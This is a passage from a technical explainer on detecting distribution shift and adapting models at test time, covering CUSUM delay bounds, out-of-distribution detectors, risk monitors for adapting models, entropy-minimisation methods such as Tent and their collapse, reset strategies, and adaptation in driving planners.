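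Combining many measurements can give a better signal. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies Lorden's bound to detecting when a language model starts making things up. It estimates that 33 measurements combined supply about 3.5 nats of information per token (a word or piece of a word). With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the shortest possible delay is then about 1.3 tokens. A camera signal that informative would reveal fog in about 4 frames, even with one false alarm per 100 hours. However, the estimate assumes that the 33 measurements are independent, so it may be too optimistic if they overlap.

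Successive frames also overlap, so their haze scores are correlated. The survey *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) describes a similar lower bound for dependent observations, in which I becomes the long-run rate at which new evidence arrives. If the correlation between neighbouring haze scores is 0.5 and fades geometrically, that rate falls to a third, and the delay grows to about 90 frames, or 226 metres. At a correlation of 0.9, the delay is about 570 frames, or nearly a minute and 1.4 kilometres. A perfectly sharp fog edge would shorten that last delay by about 100 frames, because the sudden jump in the scores would itself be evidence of a change.

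A test that ignores the correlation between frames also raises too many false alarms, because it treats a chance run of hazy-looking frames as independent evidence. By a rough calculation, a correlation of 0.5 leads to a false alarm every few minutes instead of every 100 hours.

Engineers also seldom know in advance how strong the fog will be. A test designed for a shift of one standard deviation takes about 10 frames to detect a shift of two, compared with 7.5 for a test designed for two. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) designs the test for the least favourable distributions within a specified range and bounds the extra delay in other cases. A shift weaker than the test was designed for is a bigger problem. For the same test and a shift of half a standard deviation, the average evidence in the example is exactly zero, so the total reaches the threshold only by chance, which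 takes about 260 frames, or 650 metres.

In markets, the same arithmetic gives very different delays for different changes. Suppose a fund checks daily returns and accepts one false alarm in ten years. If the typical size of daily price swings doubles, CUSUM needs about ten trading days to detect it. If instead returns vary by 1% a day and a strategy's average return drops by 0.05 percentage points a day, or about 12% a year, the drop is too small relative to the daily variation for the short formula to apply. A more precise calculation gives an average delay of about three years.

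### What detectors of unfamiliar images achieve

A haze score detects only haze. To detect changes that nobody has listed in advance, engineers use out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, which score how unusual an input is compared with the training data. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) tested such detectors on street scenes. They used vision foundation models, which are large networks trained on very broad collections of images, to turn each image into a list of numbers. Similar images get similar lists. They then fitted a probability distribution to the lists for familiar driving images and treated any image whose list had a low probability as unfamiliar.

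The researchers set each detector to flag 5% of familiar images and counted how many unfamiliar ones it missed. The best detector overall missed 36% of images with light artificial fog and none with dense artificial fog. It also caught every image with artificial raindrops on the lens, but missed 35% of images taken in real rain. These results somewhat overstate how well the detector works, because the researchers picked the best of many combinations after seeing the scores.

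Older detectors, which use the driving network's own outputs or internal signals, mostly did much worse. One that relies on the network's uncertainty missed 90% of the images with dense fog, and another did no better than chance. GradNorm, which uses the network's gradients, missed only 6% of the dense fog images, but it missed 94% of images into which the researchers had inserted artificial objects. Good performance on fog is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will handle unfamiliar objects. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (2026) also reports fundamental flaws in widely used benchmarks for unfamiliar objects.

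A detector that flags 5% of familiar frames would raise a false alarm every two seconds at 10 frames a second. Accumulating its flags with CUSUM makes it usable, and Lorden's formula gives the detection delay. If the detector flags 5% of clear frames and 64% of lightly foggy ones, each foggy frame provides about 1.28 nats of evidence. If one false alarm per 100 hours is acceptable, the delay is then about 12 frames, or 29 metres. The uncertainty-based detector flags only 10% of densely foggy frames, so it needs about 730 frames, or 1.8 kilometres. Both figures assume that frames are independent. A detector that misses one frame of a scene will probably miss the next one too, so real delays would be longer.

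### Unfamiliar inputs and dangerous inputs

An unfamiliar image can be harmless, and a model can fail on one that looks ordinary. For example, a car's model may not have been trained on pink lorries, but if it detects one and the car keeps its distance, an alarm would serve no purpose.

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use traffic signs to distinguish several cases. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which an automated vehicle is meant to operate. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign lies outside the ODD. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the training data may contain too few examples for the model to learn it. The model may also fail to learn a sign because of how engineers trained it. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector has a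 reasonable chance of detecting the Chinese sign and the rare one, but it may miss a sign the model failed to learn because of how it was trained, since images of that sign can closely resemble the training data.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested how well novelty predicts failure. They ran YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, on everyday photographs and called an image unsafe if it missed at least one person. They then measured how well three OOD detectors could tell unsafe images from safe ones, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe image gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen safe one. The three detectors scored between 52.5% and 54.3%, where guessing gives 50%.

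A monitor the researchers trained specifically to predict missed people scored 92.9%. It compares YOLOv8's internal signals with a foundation model's description of the same image and warns when the mismatch is large. It had an advantage over the OOD detectors because, unlike them, it learned from labelled examples of failure. But a simpler monitor that was trained on the same labels and used only the foundation model's description also did clearly worse.

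The trained monitor helped less in bad weather. Zimmermann and colleagues set it to reject 5% of safe images in normal conditions, then measured the share of people that YOLOv8 found in the images the monitor accepted. The monitor raised this share from 64.3% to 84.5% on ordinary photographs, but only from 66.1% to 71.4% on images with rain, snow or fog, so YOLOv8 still missed more than a quarter of the people in the bad-weather images that the monitor accepted. Across six kinds of unusual image, including cartoons and sketches, this share averaged 34.2%. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that the monitor also achieves 85% on new kinds of image, but their results contradict this.

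Unfamiliarity becomes a better warning sign as images differ more from the training data. On sketches, one of the OOD detectors did better than the trained monitor. Keser and colleagues also found some connection between familiarity and accuracy when they used a model trained on Cityscapes, a set of European street scenes, to label Indian ones. Keeping only the most familiar quarter of the images raised a standard accuracy score from 43.6 to 49.4. This is a modest gain for discarding three quarters of the images, and a car on the road has to handle the unfamiliar scenes too.

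### Monitoring the error of a changing model

An adapting model can get worse even when driving conditions stay the same, because its own updates can damage it. A detector that monitors only the images cannot detect this. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) describes an alarm for such failures. It tracks the expected error of the model version in use at each step, averaged since deployment. The alarm should go off when this average exceeds the original model's error on its original data by more than a chosen tolerance.

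If labels were available, the monitor could estimate the running error with a confidence interval, but an ordinary 95% interval is designed for a single check. Each new interval adds another chance of error, so a monitor that computes one after every batch will eventually raise a false alarm. A confidence sequence uses wider intervals that, with a chosen probability, all contain the true value at the same time, so the monitor can check any number of times. It raises the alarm when the lower bound on the running error exceeds the upper bound on the original error plus the tolerance.

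In the experiments, the probability of ever raising a false alarm was at most 20%. The researchers estimated the original error from 1,000 labelled images, which by their formula adds a margin of about 6 percentage points. With a tolerance of 5 points, a model with a measured error of 15% would trigger the alarm only once its running error was demonstrably above 26%.

The images that arrive during adaptation have no labels, so the monitor uses the model's uncertainty instead, defined as one minus the probability of its most likely class. It flags every image whose uncertainty exceeds a cut-off. After each update, the monitor runs the new model on the 1,000 labelled images and picks the cut-off that best separates right answers from wrong ones. It has to repeat this because adaptation changes the model's uncertainty; Tent, for instance, makes a model more confident whether or not it is right.

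The true error rate equals

(share flagged) − (share flagged but correct) + (share wrong but not flagged).

Without labels, the monitor can observe only the first of these quantities. It replaces the share flagged but correct with its value on the original data and leaves out the unflagged errors. The result is a valid lower bound on the error if, on average over the run, the share flagged but correct does not exceed its original value plus the share of unflagged errors.

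Suppose that 10% of the original images were flagged but correct, and that the alarm goes off when the lower bound passes 26%. Leaving sampling error aside, three kinds of fog could have these effects:

| | Uncertain when wrong | Hesitant but right | Confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40% | 40% | 12% |
| Flagged but correct | 8% | 30% | 2% |
| Wrong but not flagged | 6% | 2% | 40% |
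| True error | 38% | 12% | 50% |
| Lower bound | 30% | 30% | 2% |
| Does the assumption hold? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Result | Correct alarm | False alarm | No alarm |

The assumption protects only against false alarms, so the monitor can miss a failure even when the assumption holds. This happens with the confidently wrong model, which easily satisfies the assumption.

### What the experiments found

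Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitor with four adaptation methods, including Tent, on several streams of images. It correctly raised no alarm on ordinary photographs with no shift, or on satellite images from later years, where the error rose but stayed within the tolerance. On photographs with the strongest level of artificial noise (severity 5), it raised an alarm in fewer than 25 steps for every method. Treating the model's uncertainty as if it were the true error worked much worse. This raised a false alarm on unshifted images with one method and missed the rise in error on a set of school portraits with all four.

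Each step on the photographs used a batch of 32, so 25 steps took 800 images. A camera recording 10 frames a second needs 80 seconds to capture that many, and the car travels 2 kilometres in that time. The monitor's theory also assumes that the images are independent of each other, and the researchers shuffled theirs. Consecutive frames from a car are not independent, so neither the detection speed nor the false-alarm guarantee applies directly to driving.

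The monitor also detected collapse, in which repeated updates make a model worse than its frozen version. The researchers caused it by running Tent with a very high learning rate, after which the model gave every image the same label. The monitor raised an alarm soon afterwards. The labelled images probably explain why it worked even though it relies on the uncertainty of a broken model. A collapsed model gets nearly all of these images wrong, so the best cut-off flags almost everything, and the estimated error jumps.

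Running the model on 1,000 of those labelled images after every batch of 32 frames adds about 31 evaluations per new frame. Using 100 labelled images adds about three, and in the experiments the smaller set delayed the alarm only slightly, if at all.

Uncertainty failed as a signal for two methods that adapt only the network's last layer. These methods rescale that layer at every step, which at first makes uncertainty nearly equal across images. Flags based on uncertainty then no longer separate right answers from wrong ones, and the monitor missed severe shifts. An image's distance from the nearest typical example of a class worked better as a signal. Engineers therefore have to match the signal to the adaptation method, and they need labelled tests to check whether the signal works.

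### Late and missed alarms

The running average reacts slowly to abrupt change. Suppose a model's error rate is 5% for 10,000 steps and then jumps to 50%. The average passes 10% only after another 1,250 steps, because it still includes the 10,000 earlier ones. That delay is 125 seconds, or about 3 kilometres, if each step is one frame, and more than an hour and 100 kilometres if each step is a batch of 32 frames. The margin for sampling error lengthens the delay. The alarms in fewer than 25 steps came from streams that were noisy from the first image, so no earlier low-error steps held the average down.

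CUSUM avoids this problem because it resets to zero. With a label for every frame, it would detect the same jump from 5% to 50% in about 18 frames on average, at one false alarm per 100 hours. The confidence sequence is slower partly because its guarantee is stricter. It limits the probability that a false alarm ever occurs, while CUSUM limits how often false alarms occur. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that their delays may be too long where a late alarm does far more harm than a false one, and suggest relaxing the guarantee there.

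Without labels, CUSUM needs another signal whose normal behaviour is known. The adapting model's own uncertainty is a poor choice because each update can change it even if the road stays the same. Scores from a frozen network avoid this problem because adaptation cannot alter them. Monitoring these scores can detect fog quickly, but it doesn't measure how well the adapted model performs in it.

The monitor also cannot show whether adaptation is helping, because it compares the adapted model's error with the unadapted model's error in the original conditions. In fog the unadapted model might do even worse, so switching back to it after an alarm might not help. Even if there is no alarm, adapting may have been no better than doing nothing. Running the same monitor on the unadapted model does not reliably show which model is better, because at severity 5 that model violated the monitor's assumption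 throughout the stream.

Schirmer and colleagues could check the assumption because they had labels for their test images. It held in most of their tests after a short initial period, but a car in fog has no labels and cannot repeat the check. A forecaster of daily returns gets the label for each forecast the next day, so a trading firm can use the version of the monitor that works with labels and needs no assumption about uncertainty. The firm still has to choose a measure of loss with a fixed maximum and account for the tendency of forecast errors to cluster in turbulent weeks. A lender's labels can take years to arrive, so its situation is closer to the car's.

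## How models update themselves, and how the updates fail

Once a system has detected a change, it needs a rule for changing the model. In *Towards Understanding GD with Hard and Conjugate Pseudo-Labels for Test-Time Adaptation*, Wang and Wibisono (2022) describe the loop that most such rules share. The model receives an unlabelled input, makes a substitute label (a pseudo-label) from its own prediction, and takes a step that reduces the resulting proxy loss ℓ:

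θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇ℓ(θₜ; xₜ),

where θ are the model's weights and η is the step size. For a simple two-class problem, they prove that some versions of this loop approach the best possible classifier. The proof assumes that the starting model already does better than guessing in the new conditions.

### Recomputing normalisation statistics

The smallest update replaces the mean and spread stored in a model's batch normalisation layers, and it needs no loss function. Each layer turns an internal signal x into γ(x − μ)/σ + β, where the mean μ and spread σ come from the training images and γ and β are learned weights. In fog many signals shrink, so the old μ and σ no longer fit, and the system can measure new ones on incoming images.

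A handful of images gives a noisy estimate. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, therefore mix old and new:

μ = N/(N + n) · μ_train + n/(N + n) · μ_new,

and likewise for σ². Here n is the number of new images and N is the number of images that the training statistics count for. If a signal averages 10 in clear weather and 4 in fog, then with N = 16 the mixed mean after ten foggy frames is 7.7. A larger N gives a steadier estimate that follows the fog more slowly.

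This raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 48.6% with eight images at a time, and to 50.7% with all 50,000. A car's camera records eight frames in 0.8 seconds, while the car travels 20 metres, though those frames are correlated. The gain disappeared for networks first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, and the largest of these got slightly worse. The method may therefore not help a modern, broadly trained model.

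Correlated images cause a more serious problem. If every frame in a batch shows the back of a lorry, the signals that indicate a lorry are part of the batch average, and subtracting the average removes them. This helps explain why accuracy more than halved in Zhang and colleagues' test when images of the same class arrived together.

### Entropy minimisation

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) also recomputes the statistics, but then trains γ and β, which are less than 1% of the model's weights, to make its predictions more confident. The loss is the entropy of each prediction, H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, averaged over the batch, where pₖ is the probability of class k. Tent predicts before it updates, so each update helps only from the next batch onwards.

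Tent reduces the entropy of a model's predictions, on the reasoning that confident predictions are right more often than uncertain ones. On ImageNet-C, it had an error of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recomputing the normalization statistics alone. But entropy depends only on the predictions, so a step that reduces it strengthens whichever class already has the highest probability.

Take a prediction of 0.6 for "pedestrian" and 0.4 for "no pedestrian". Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, give the change that lowers entropy fastest. Each class's score, the number that the model converts into a probability, moves in proportion to

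pₖ(log pₖ + H).

H is 0.673 here, so a step of size 1 raises the "pedestrian" score by 0.097 and lowers the other by the same amount. The last two rows of the table show the true loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class.

| | Before | After one step |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "pedestrian" | 0.600 | 0.646 |
| Entropy | 0.673 | 0.650 |
| True loss if there is a pedestrian | 0.511 | 0.437 |
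| True loss if there is no pedestrian | 0.916 | 1.038 |

The update is identical in both cases and lowers entropy in both. After six such steps, the probability of "pedestrian" is 0.93, whether or not a pedestrian is there. Real updates are smaller and change weights that all images share, so other images can offset one image's error. Tent therefore works when correct predictions contribute most of the update. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) notes more generally that two classifiers with opposite labels can reach almost the same minimal entropy, so entropy alone cannot identify the right one.

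Tent's experiments include a failure of this kind. When a model trained on photographed house numbers had to read handwritten digits, Tent cut its error from 18.2% to 10.0%. On the reverse shift, from handwritten digits to house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. The second model got 28.7% of its answers right before adapting, compared with 10% for guessing, so a deep network can start out better than guessing and still get worse when it adapts.

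### Filtering the images and anchoring the weights

One repair is to learn only from predictions that are probably right. EATA, the method of *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2022), skips images whose entropy exceeds a threshold, usually 0.4 times the logarithm of the number of classes. With two classes the threshold is 0.28, so EATA would ignore the 0.6 prediction and learn only from predictions above about 0.92. The filter removes low-confidence errors, but the model still learns from confident ones. The filter also discards some useful images, since *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) notes that high-entropy images are not always harmful.

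EATA also skips images whose predictions resemble the average of earlier ones, so that a hundred similar frames do not count a hundred times. Finally, it adds a penalty

λ Σ ωᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

that holds each weight θᵢ near its original value θᵢ⁰, most firmly where the weight matters most to the original task. This addresses forgetting, in which a model adapted to fog gets worse in clear weather. As *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024) explains, engineers calculate the importances ωᵢ once, before adaptation starts, from a small set of unlabelled images of the original kind.

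The filters are sensitive to their settings. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, EATA's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C differed on average by only 0.09 percentage points from the accuracy with recomputed statistics alone, so its training steps had almost no effect. The study attributes this to the reliability filter, but the similarity filter is a more likely cause. It rejected any prediction whose cosine similarity to the running average was above 0.05. With ten equally common classes, the average prediction is about 0.1 for each class, and the lowest possible similarity to it is about 0.32, so the filter would reject nearly everything after the first batch. With 1,000 classes, the minimum is about 0.03, and confident predictions can pass.

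SAR combines similar filtering with a different safeguard. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023), it looks for a flat region of the entropy loss, where entropy stays low even if the weights move slightly, so a noisy update does less damage. SAR also restores the model when the loss on a batch collapses.

### An averaged teacher

CoTTA keeps two copies of the model. The student learns by gradient steps, and the teacher, which supplies the pseudo-labels, is a slow average of past students:

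θ_teacher ← aθ_teacher + (1 − a)θ_student,

with a just below 1. The teacher also averages its predictions over several altered versions of each image. Both kinds of averaging reduce random errors. They do little about an error that recurs in every foggy frame, because the student keeps learning it and the teacher slowly absorbs it.

CoTTA therefore also resets a random 0.1% of the weights to their original values at every step. After 1,000 steps, about 63% of the weights have been reset at least once, but each starts drifting again immediately. The extra copy and the repeated predictions make CoTTA use more memory and computation than Tent.

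### A self-supervised side task

Test-time training gives the model a second task whose answers the system can generate itself. For example, the system can rotate an image by a quarter turn and train the network to recognise the rotation. Engineers train the network on both tasks before deployment, with some weights shared between the tasks and others used for only one. During use, only the shared weights change, by gradient steps on the second task, as *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* describes.

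These labels are always correct, so the network doesn't risk learning from wrong pseudo-labels. But getting better at the side task may not help with the main one. In fog, the road surface may still show which way is up when pedestrians are no longer visible, so a network could keep improving at rotation without finding more people. Wang and colleagues warn that too much progress on a side task can interfere with the main task. In their comparison on CIFAR-10-C, the error was 40.8% for the frozen model, 17.5% for test-time training, 17.3% for recomputed statistics and 14.3% for Tent. Test-time training also requires changes to the original training, so engineers cannot add it to a finished model.

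### Fixed weights and recent history

A model can also respond to new conditions without changing any weights, if engineers have trained it to infer those conditions from recent experience. Rapid motor adaptation, a method for legged robots, works this way. In simulation, engineers vary friction, load and terrain, and a control policy learns to walk using a short numerical code that describes them. A real robot cannot measure these conditions directly, so a second network learns to estimate the code from recent movements and commands. On the real robot the weights of both networks stay fixed and only the estimate changes:

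zₜ = g(recent observations and actions), actionₜ = π(observationₜ, zₜ).

A car could infer road grip in the same way. If it brakes to decelerate at 3 m/s² but measures only 1.5 m/s², the surface is probably slippery. Unlike entropy, this signal comes from the world's response to an action, so it can show that the model is wrong.

The estimate requires no gradient steps, so it can change as fast as new evidence arrives. With a two-second window, a misleading frame stops having any effect after 20 more frames, whereas its effect on Tent's weights can last indefinitely. A network with open-ended memory doesn't have this guarantee. Engineers must also train on a wide enough range of conditions before deployment. If they never simulated ice, the second network may describe it as the most similar surface in its training data.

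### How collapse develops

In methods that carry weight changes forward, each update affects the predictions used for the next one. If the model is slightly biased towards one class, an entropy-minimisation step increases that bias. The model then assigns more images to that class, and updates on those images increase the bias further.

Kang and Guo quantify this. If every image in a batch has the same top class, the average probability of that class is at least e^(−H), where H is now the batch's average entropy. This lower bound is 51% at an entropy of 0.673 and rises to 90% once updates have reduced entropy to 0.1. Driving produces such batches because 64 consecutive frames of the same empty road should all get the same answer. The danger comes at the next junction, when the answer should change but the model's bias has grown.

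Damaged images can produce the same effect even when their true classes vary. Kang and Guo studied vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a cat". Heavy noise made the model's internal descriptions of different images more alike, raising their average similarity from 0.79 to 0.92. This biased predictions towards the same few classes, and Tent amplified the bias. In six of the seven models tested, Tent collapsed on at least some kinds of damage, where on average it put 61% to 96% of images into one class that should have held 10%.

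Much of this does not show in average accuracy. With one popular model, CLIP ViT-B/16, Tent raised mean accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 61.2% to 62.0%, while accuracy on noisy images fell from 44.7% to 24.0%. On images with weather effects, which were less alike than the noisy ones, accuracy rose from 76.5% to 84.8%. Kang and Guo's remedy, CAMA, rewards variety within a batch and keeps the batch's average prediction close to a class mix estimated at the start of the stream. It prevented every collapse they observed, but it needs a memory of earlier images when classes are strongly correlated in time, as they are on a road.

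Adaptation can also improve a model before ruining it. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, reproduced this with two classes of points in a plane, a shift that rotated them slightly and added noise, and a tiny network adapted by Tent. With moderate noise, accuracy rose and stayed high. With much stronger noise at nearly a right angle to the direction that separates the classes, accuracy rose at first, then fell as the updates continued past the good solution to one that made very confident predictions from the noise. Entropy fell throughout, so it could not be used to detect when accuracy began to drop. The size of the weights was not a useful warning either, because in a full-size network it grew noticeably only after accuracy had collapsed.

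### The long-run test of 2023

Most early experiments were too short to show such reversals. Press and colleagues built a benchmark called Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), in which one kind of image damage gradually changes into another. Each run has 7.5 million images, or almost nine days of driving at 10 frames a second. They chose the damage so that a frozen ResNet-50 stayed near 34%, 17% or 2% accuracy throughout a run.

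Their own method, RDumb, is EATA without the weight penalty, and it resets the model to its original weights every 1,000 steps. The table gives mean accuracy for several of the methods they tested.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Recomputed statistics | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
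| EATA without the penalty | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Almost every earlier method that trained its weights ended below the frozen model in some setting. Recomputing statistics did not, probably because it carried nothing from one batch to the next. EATA did not fall below the frozen model with ResNet-50, but it did with some transformers, a newer type of network. With one of these, it scored 38.5% on the medium level, against 42.0% for the frozen version. RDumb also fell below the frozen model once, scoring 8.0% against 9.3% on the hard level with another transformer. EATA's ResNet-50 result also depends on the implementation. In a 2026 rerun, it scored 0.8% on the hard level, below the frozen model's 1.3%.

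A short or easy test can miss these failures. On an older benchmark a tenth as long, CoTTA looked safe, with 34.0% accuracy against 18.0% for the frozen model. Tent did not collapse on CIFAR-10-C even after 100 million images, so the absence of collapse on a small benchmark is weak evidence that a method will be stable on a larger task.

### When to reset, and how much

Periodic resets work because adaptation improves accuracy quickly and degrades it more slowly. Without resets, the method underlying RDumb reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps. Press and colleagues tried reset intervals from 125 to 2,000 steps on separate data. Accuracy was 42.1% with resets every 125 steps, peaked at 46.7% with resets every 1,000, and was still 46.4% with resets every 2,000. At 10 frames a second and 64 frames per batch, 1,000 steps take an hour and 47 minutes, so a car whose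 model started to collapse early in that period could drive a long way before the next reset.

Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reset when predictions become unusually concentrated. Their method averages the class scores over a batch, converts them into probabilities p̂ₖ, and computes

C = Σ p̂ₖ log p̂ₖ.

C is zero when all the probability is on one class and becomes more negative as the probability spreads out. The method resets when C rises above its running average. This average starts high after each reset, which gives the model time to adapt, and then falls towards the current value of C. Ordinary fluctuations in C will therefore trigger some resets even in a healthy model.

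The reset usually restores only the layers nearest the output, because wrong pseudo-labels tend to damage those first. The share of layers it restores is r₀ + λ(C − C̄), up to 100%, where C̄ is the running average of C. At 50%, it restores the last eight layers of a 15-layer network. A penalty then pulls important weights back towards their average values from earlier periods, and it pulls harder when the frozen and adapted models disagree on more images.

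Lim and colleagues added each kind of reset to ROID, a method that continually blends the adapted weights with the original ones. On the hard level of CCC, accuracy was 12.5% without resets, 15.4% with periodic resets and 22.2% with adaptive, partial ones. On the easy and medium levels, periodic resets slightly lowered accuracy, while adaptive ones raised it by 1.5 and 2.3 points respectively. When the duration of each kind of damage varied at random on the hard level, accuracy was 16.5% without resets, 16.0% with periodic resets and 21.6% with adaptive ones.

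If the fog is still there, a full reset returns the car to a model that has not adapted to fog. Lim and colleagues measured the effect of resets in RDumb by comparing accuracy in the ten batches before each reset with the ten after it. About 40% of resets lowered accuracy, by 11.55 points on average, while the others raised it by an average of 4.32. On average, a reset therefore lowered accuracy immediately by about 2 points, so the benefit of periodic resets comes later, from preventing collapse. After a harmful reset, the model needed 214 batches on average to regain its earlier accuracy. At 10 frames a second that is 23 minutes, or 34 kilometres. Partial resets were harmful almost as often (38%), but the loss was only 2.5 points and recovery took 32 batches, or about 5 kilometres.

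Full resets also prevent long-term learning. In a test that repeated the same four kinds of damage 20 times, accuracy barely changed with periodic resets, going from 35.6% on the first round to 35.8% on the last, but rose from 35.7% to 43.0% with adaptive resets.

The trigger cannot distinguish a collapsed model from a working one on a road where nearly everything really is one class. Lim and colleagues argue that the running average adjusts to such roads, and that an unnecessary reset does little harm because skewed batches make bad training data anyway. In one of their experiments, allowing more unnecessary resets improved average accuracy. But an average can miss resets that come at a bad time. A car that turns onto a foggy motorway, for example, could trigger a reset just when what the model has learned is most useful.

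### Choosing between the families

A system can easily undo an update if it keeps a copy of the original weights. Tent and its successors change about 53,000 of ResNet-50's 25.5 million weights. But restoring those weights does not undo the adapted model's past decisions or return a car to where it was before the model steered it.

| Family | Needed before deployment | Speed | How to reverse it | Typical failure |
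|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputed statistics | Batch normalisation layers | No gradient steps; can help after about eight independent images | Restore the training statistics | Removes the class signal when all images look alike |
| Entropy minimisation (Tent) | A trained model | One gradient step per batch, which helps from the next batch | Restore under 1% of the weights | Strengthens errors until the model collapses |
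| Filtering (EATA, SAR) | Thresholds and, for EATA, some images of the original kind | Similar to Tent, with fewer images to learn from | As for Tent | Learns from confident errors, or rejects nearly every image |
| Averaged teacher (CoTTA) | A trained model and a set of image alterations | Slower, with two copies and several predictions per image | Restore all changed weights; a few return at each step | Absorbs errors that keep recurring |
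| Side task (test-time training) | Joint training on both tasks | Gradient steps on the side task | Restore the shared weights | Improves at the side task only |
| Recent history with fixed weights | Training across many known conditions | As fast as evidence arrives | Happens by itself as old inputs leave the window | Misjudges conditions outside its training |

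## Adapting a driving system while it drives

A driving system has to plan a path for the car, so adaptation that helps it find pedestrians is useful only if it also makes the path safer, which it does not always do. In one of the experiments below, adaptation brought planned paths closer to a human driver's but also increased collisions.

### How a perception error becomes a planning error

An end-to-end driving model is a single network, trained as a whole, that turns sensor data into a path for the next few seconds. Most still have three parts. Perception locates lanes and road users, prediction estimates where the road users will go, and planning chooses the car's path.

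Perception errors can grow as they pass through prediction to planning. Suppose fog makes perception misjudge a cyclist's movement by 30 centimetres between two frames a tenth of a second apart. A predictor that used only these two frames would get the cyclist's speed wrong by 3 m/s. Three seconds ahead, it would place the cyclist 9 metres from the true position, and the planner might brake for no reason or steer into the cyclist's path. Real predictors use more frames, which smooths out random errors but not persistent ones. Jin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *EvoPSF*, argue that planning failures often come from wrong predictions about the few road users that matter most.

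The parts of the network pass each other internal signals as well as lists of detected objects. Updating perception changes those signals, but the planner was trained on the original ones, so it can choose a worse path even when detection improves.

Most work on adaptation in driving nevertheless updates only perception, and Jin and colleagues note that few studies check the planned path that results. A recent example, *CodeMerge* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), saves versions of the model as it adapts and averages the weights of the most informative ones. To choose them with little computation, it stores a short numerical summary of the data behind each version. On a corrupted version of nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore, this raised the object-detection score by 14.9% and the tracking score by 19.3%. Yang and colleagues also report better prediction and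 planning, although they did not adapt those parts.

When the planner is uncertain, EvoPSF selects the road users that most influence the plan and compares their predicted positions with where perception finds them in the next frame. It uses the difference as a loss to update the model. This requires no labels, but it relies on perception that is operating in the same changed conditions, such as fog. The loss leaves out any pedestrian that perception misses, and a confident but wrong detection gives the model a wrong target.

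### Planning for the most pessimistic model

An older approach leaves the weights alone and changes how the system chooses a plan. The ensemble that Filos and colleagues introduced in 2020, described earlier, judges each plan by the lowest rating any of its models gives it. If qₖ(y|x) is the likelihood under model k that an expert would drive path y in scene x, the system chooses

y* = arg max_y min_k log qₖ(y|x).

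The models learned to drive in one simulated town and were tested on roundabouts, hills and unusual turns that the training had not included. The pessimistic ensemble completed 42% of roundabout trips without an infraction, compared with 20% for a single model of the same kind. On hills, the figures were 87.5% and 70%. Averaging the models' ratings instead of taking the lowest gave 38% on roundabouts and 97.5% on hills, so most of the benefit may come from using several models rather than from pessimism.

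Disagreement among the models also gave useful warning of crashes four seconds ahead, or 100 metres at 25 m/s, so it was a reasonable trigger for the variant that requests help from a human driver and learns from the answer. In the experiments, the simulator's autopilot stood in for the human driver, and the success rate rose with the number of answers. Filos and colleagues warn that this kind of learning needs many examples and can make a model lose earlier skills.

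### Making the planner more decisive

*Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) changes the planner's weights without using labels. Its base planner, Hydra-MDP, scores 8,192 fixed paths and picks the highest-scoring one. Centaur takes 100 of these paths, groups them into five directions from sharp left to sharp right, and adds up the scores in each group. It divides each sum by the total to get five shares, then changes the weights to reduce the entropy of those shares.

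Suppose the shares are 5% sharp left, 40% slight left, 45% forward and 5% for each of the two right turns. The entropy is 1.18, and the maximum for five groups is 1.61. If updates raise "forward" to 71% and cut "slight left" to 20% and the other three to 3% each, the entropy falls to 0.88.

This can demote a single high-scoring path whose neighbours all score badly. At one roundabout, the original planner chose such a path to the left, into oncoming traffic, and the adapted planner went right. But the entropy would fall to the same 0.88 if "slight left" rose to 71% and "forward" dropped to 20%. Jin and colleagues also warn that Centaur may reinforce wrong decisions, a weakness it shares with Tent.

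Before each plan, Centaur takes one gradient step, averaged over four past frames. It updates only the part of the network that scores paths and leaves perception fixed. The researchers tested it on NAVSIM, a benchmark that plays out each planned path in a recorded scene while other road users move as they did in the recording. The NAVSIM score, from 0 to 100, combines collisions, staying on the road, safety margin, comfort and progress.

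Centaur raised the score from 90.3 to 92.6, and human drivers scored 94.8. The score for keeping a safe time to collision rose from 93.9 to 98.0, while the score for progress fell slightly. On the official leaderboard, which uses a slightly different version of the benchmark, Centaur averaged 92.1 over three training runs, compared with 91.3 for an ensemble of three Hydra-MDP models.

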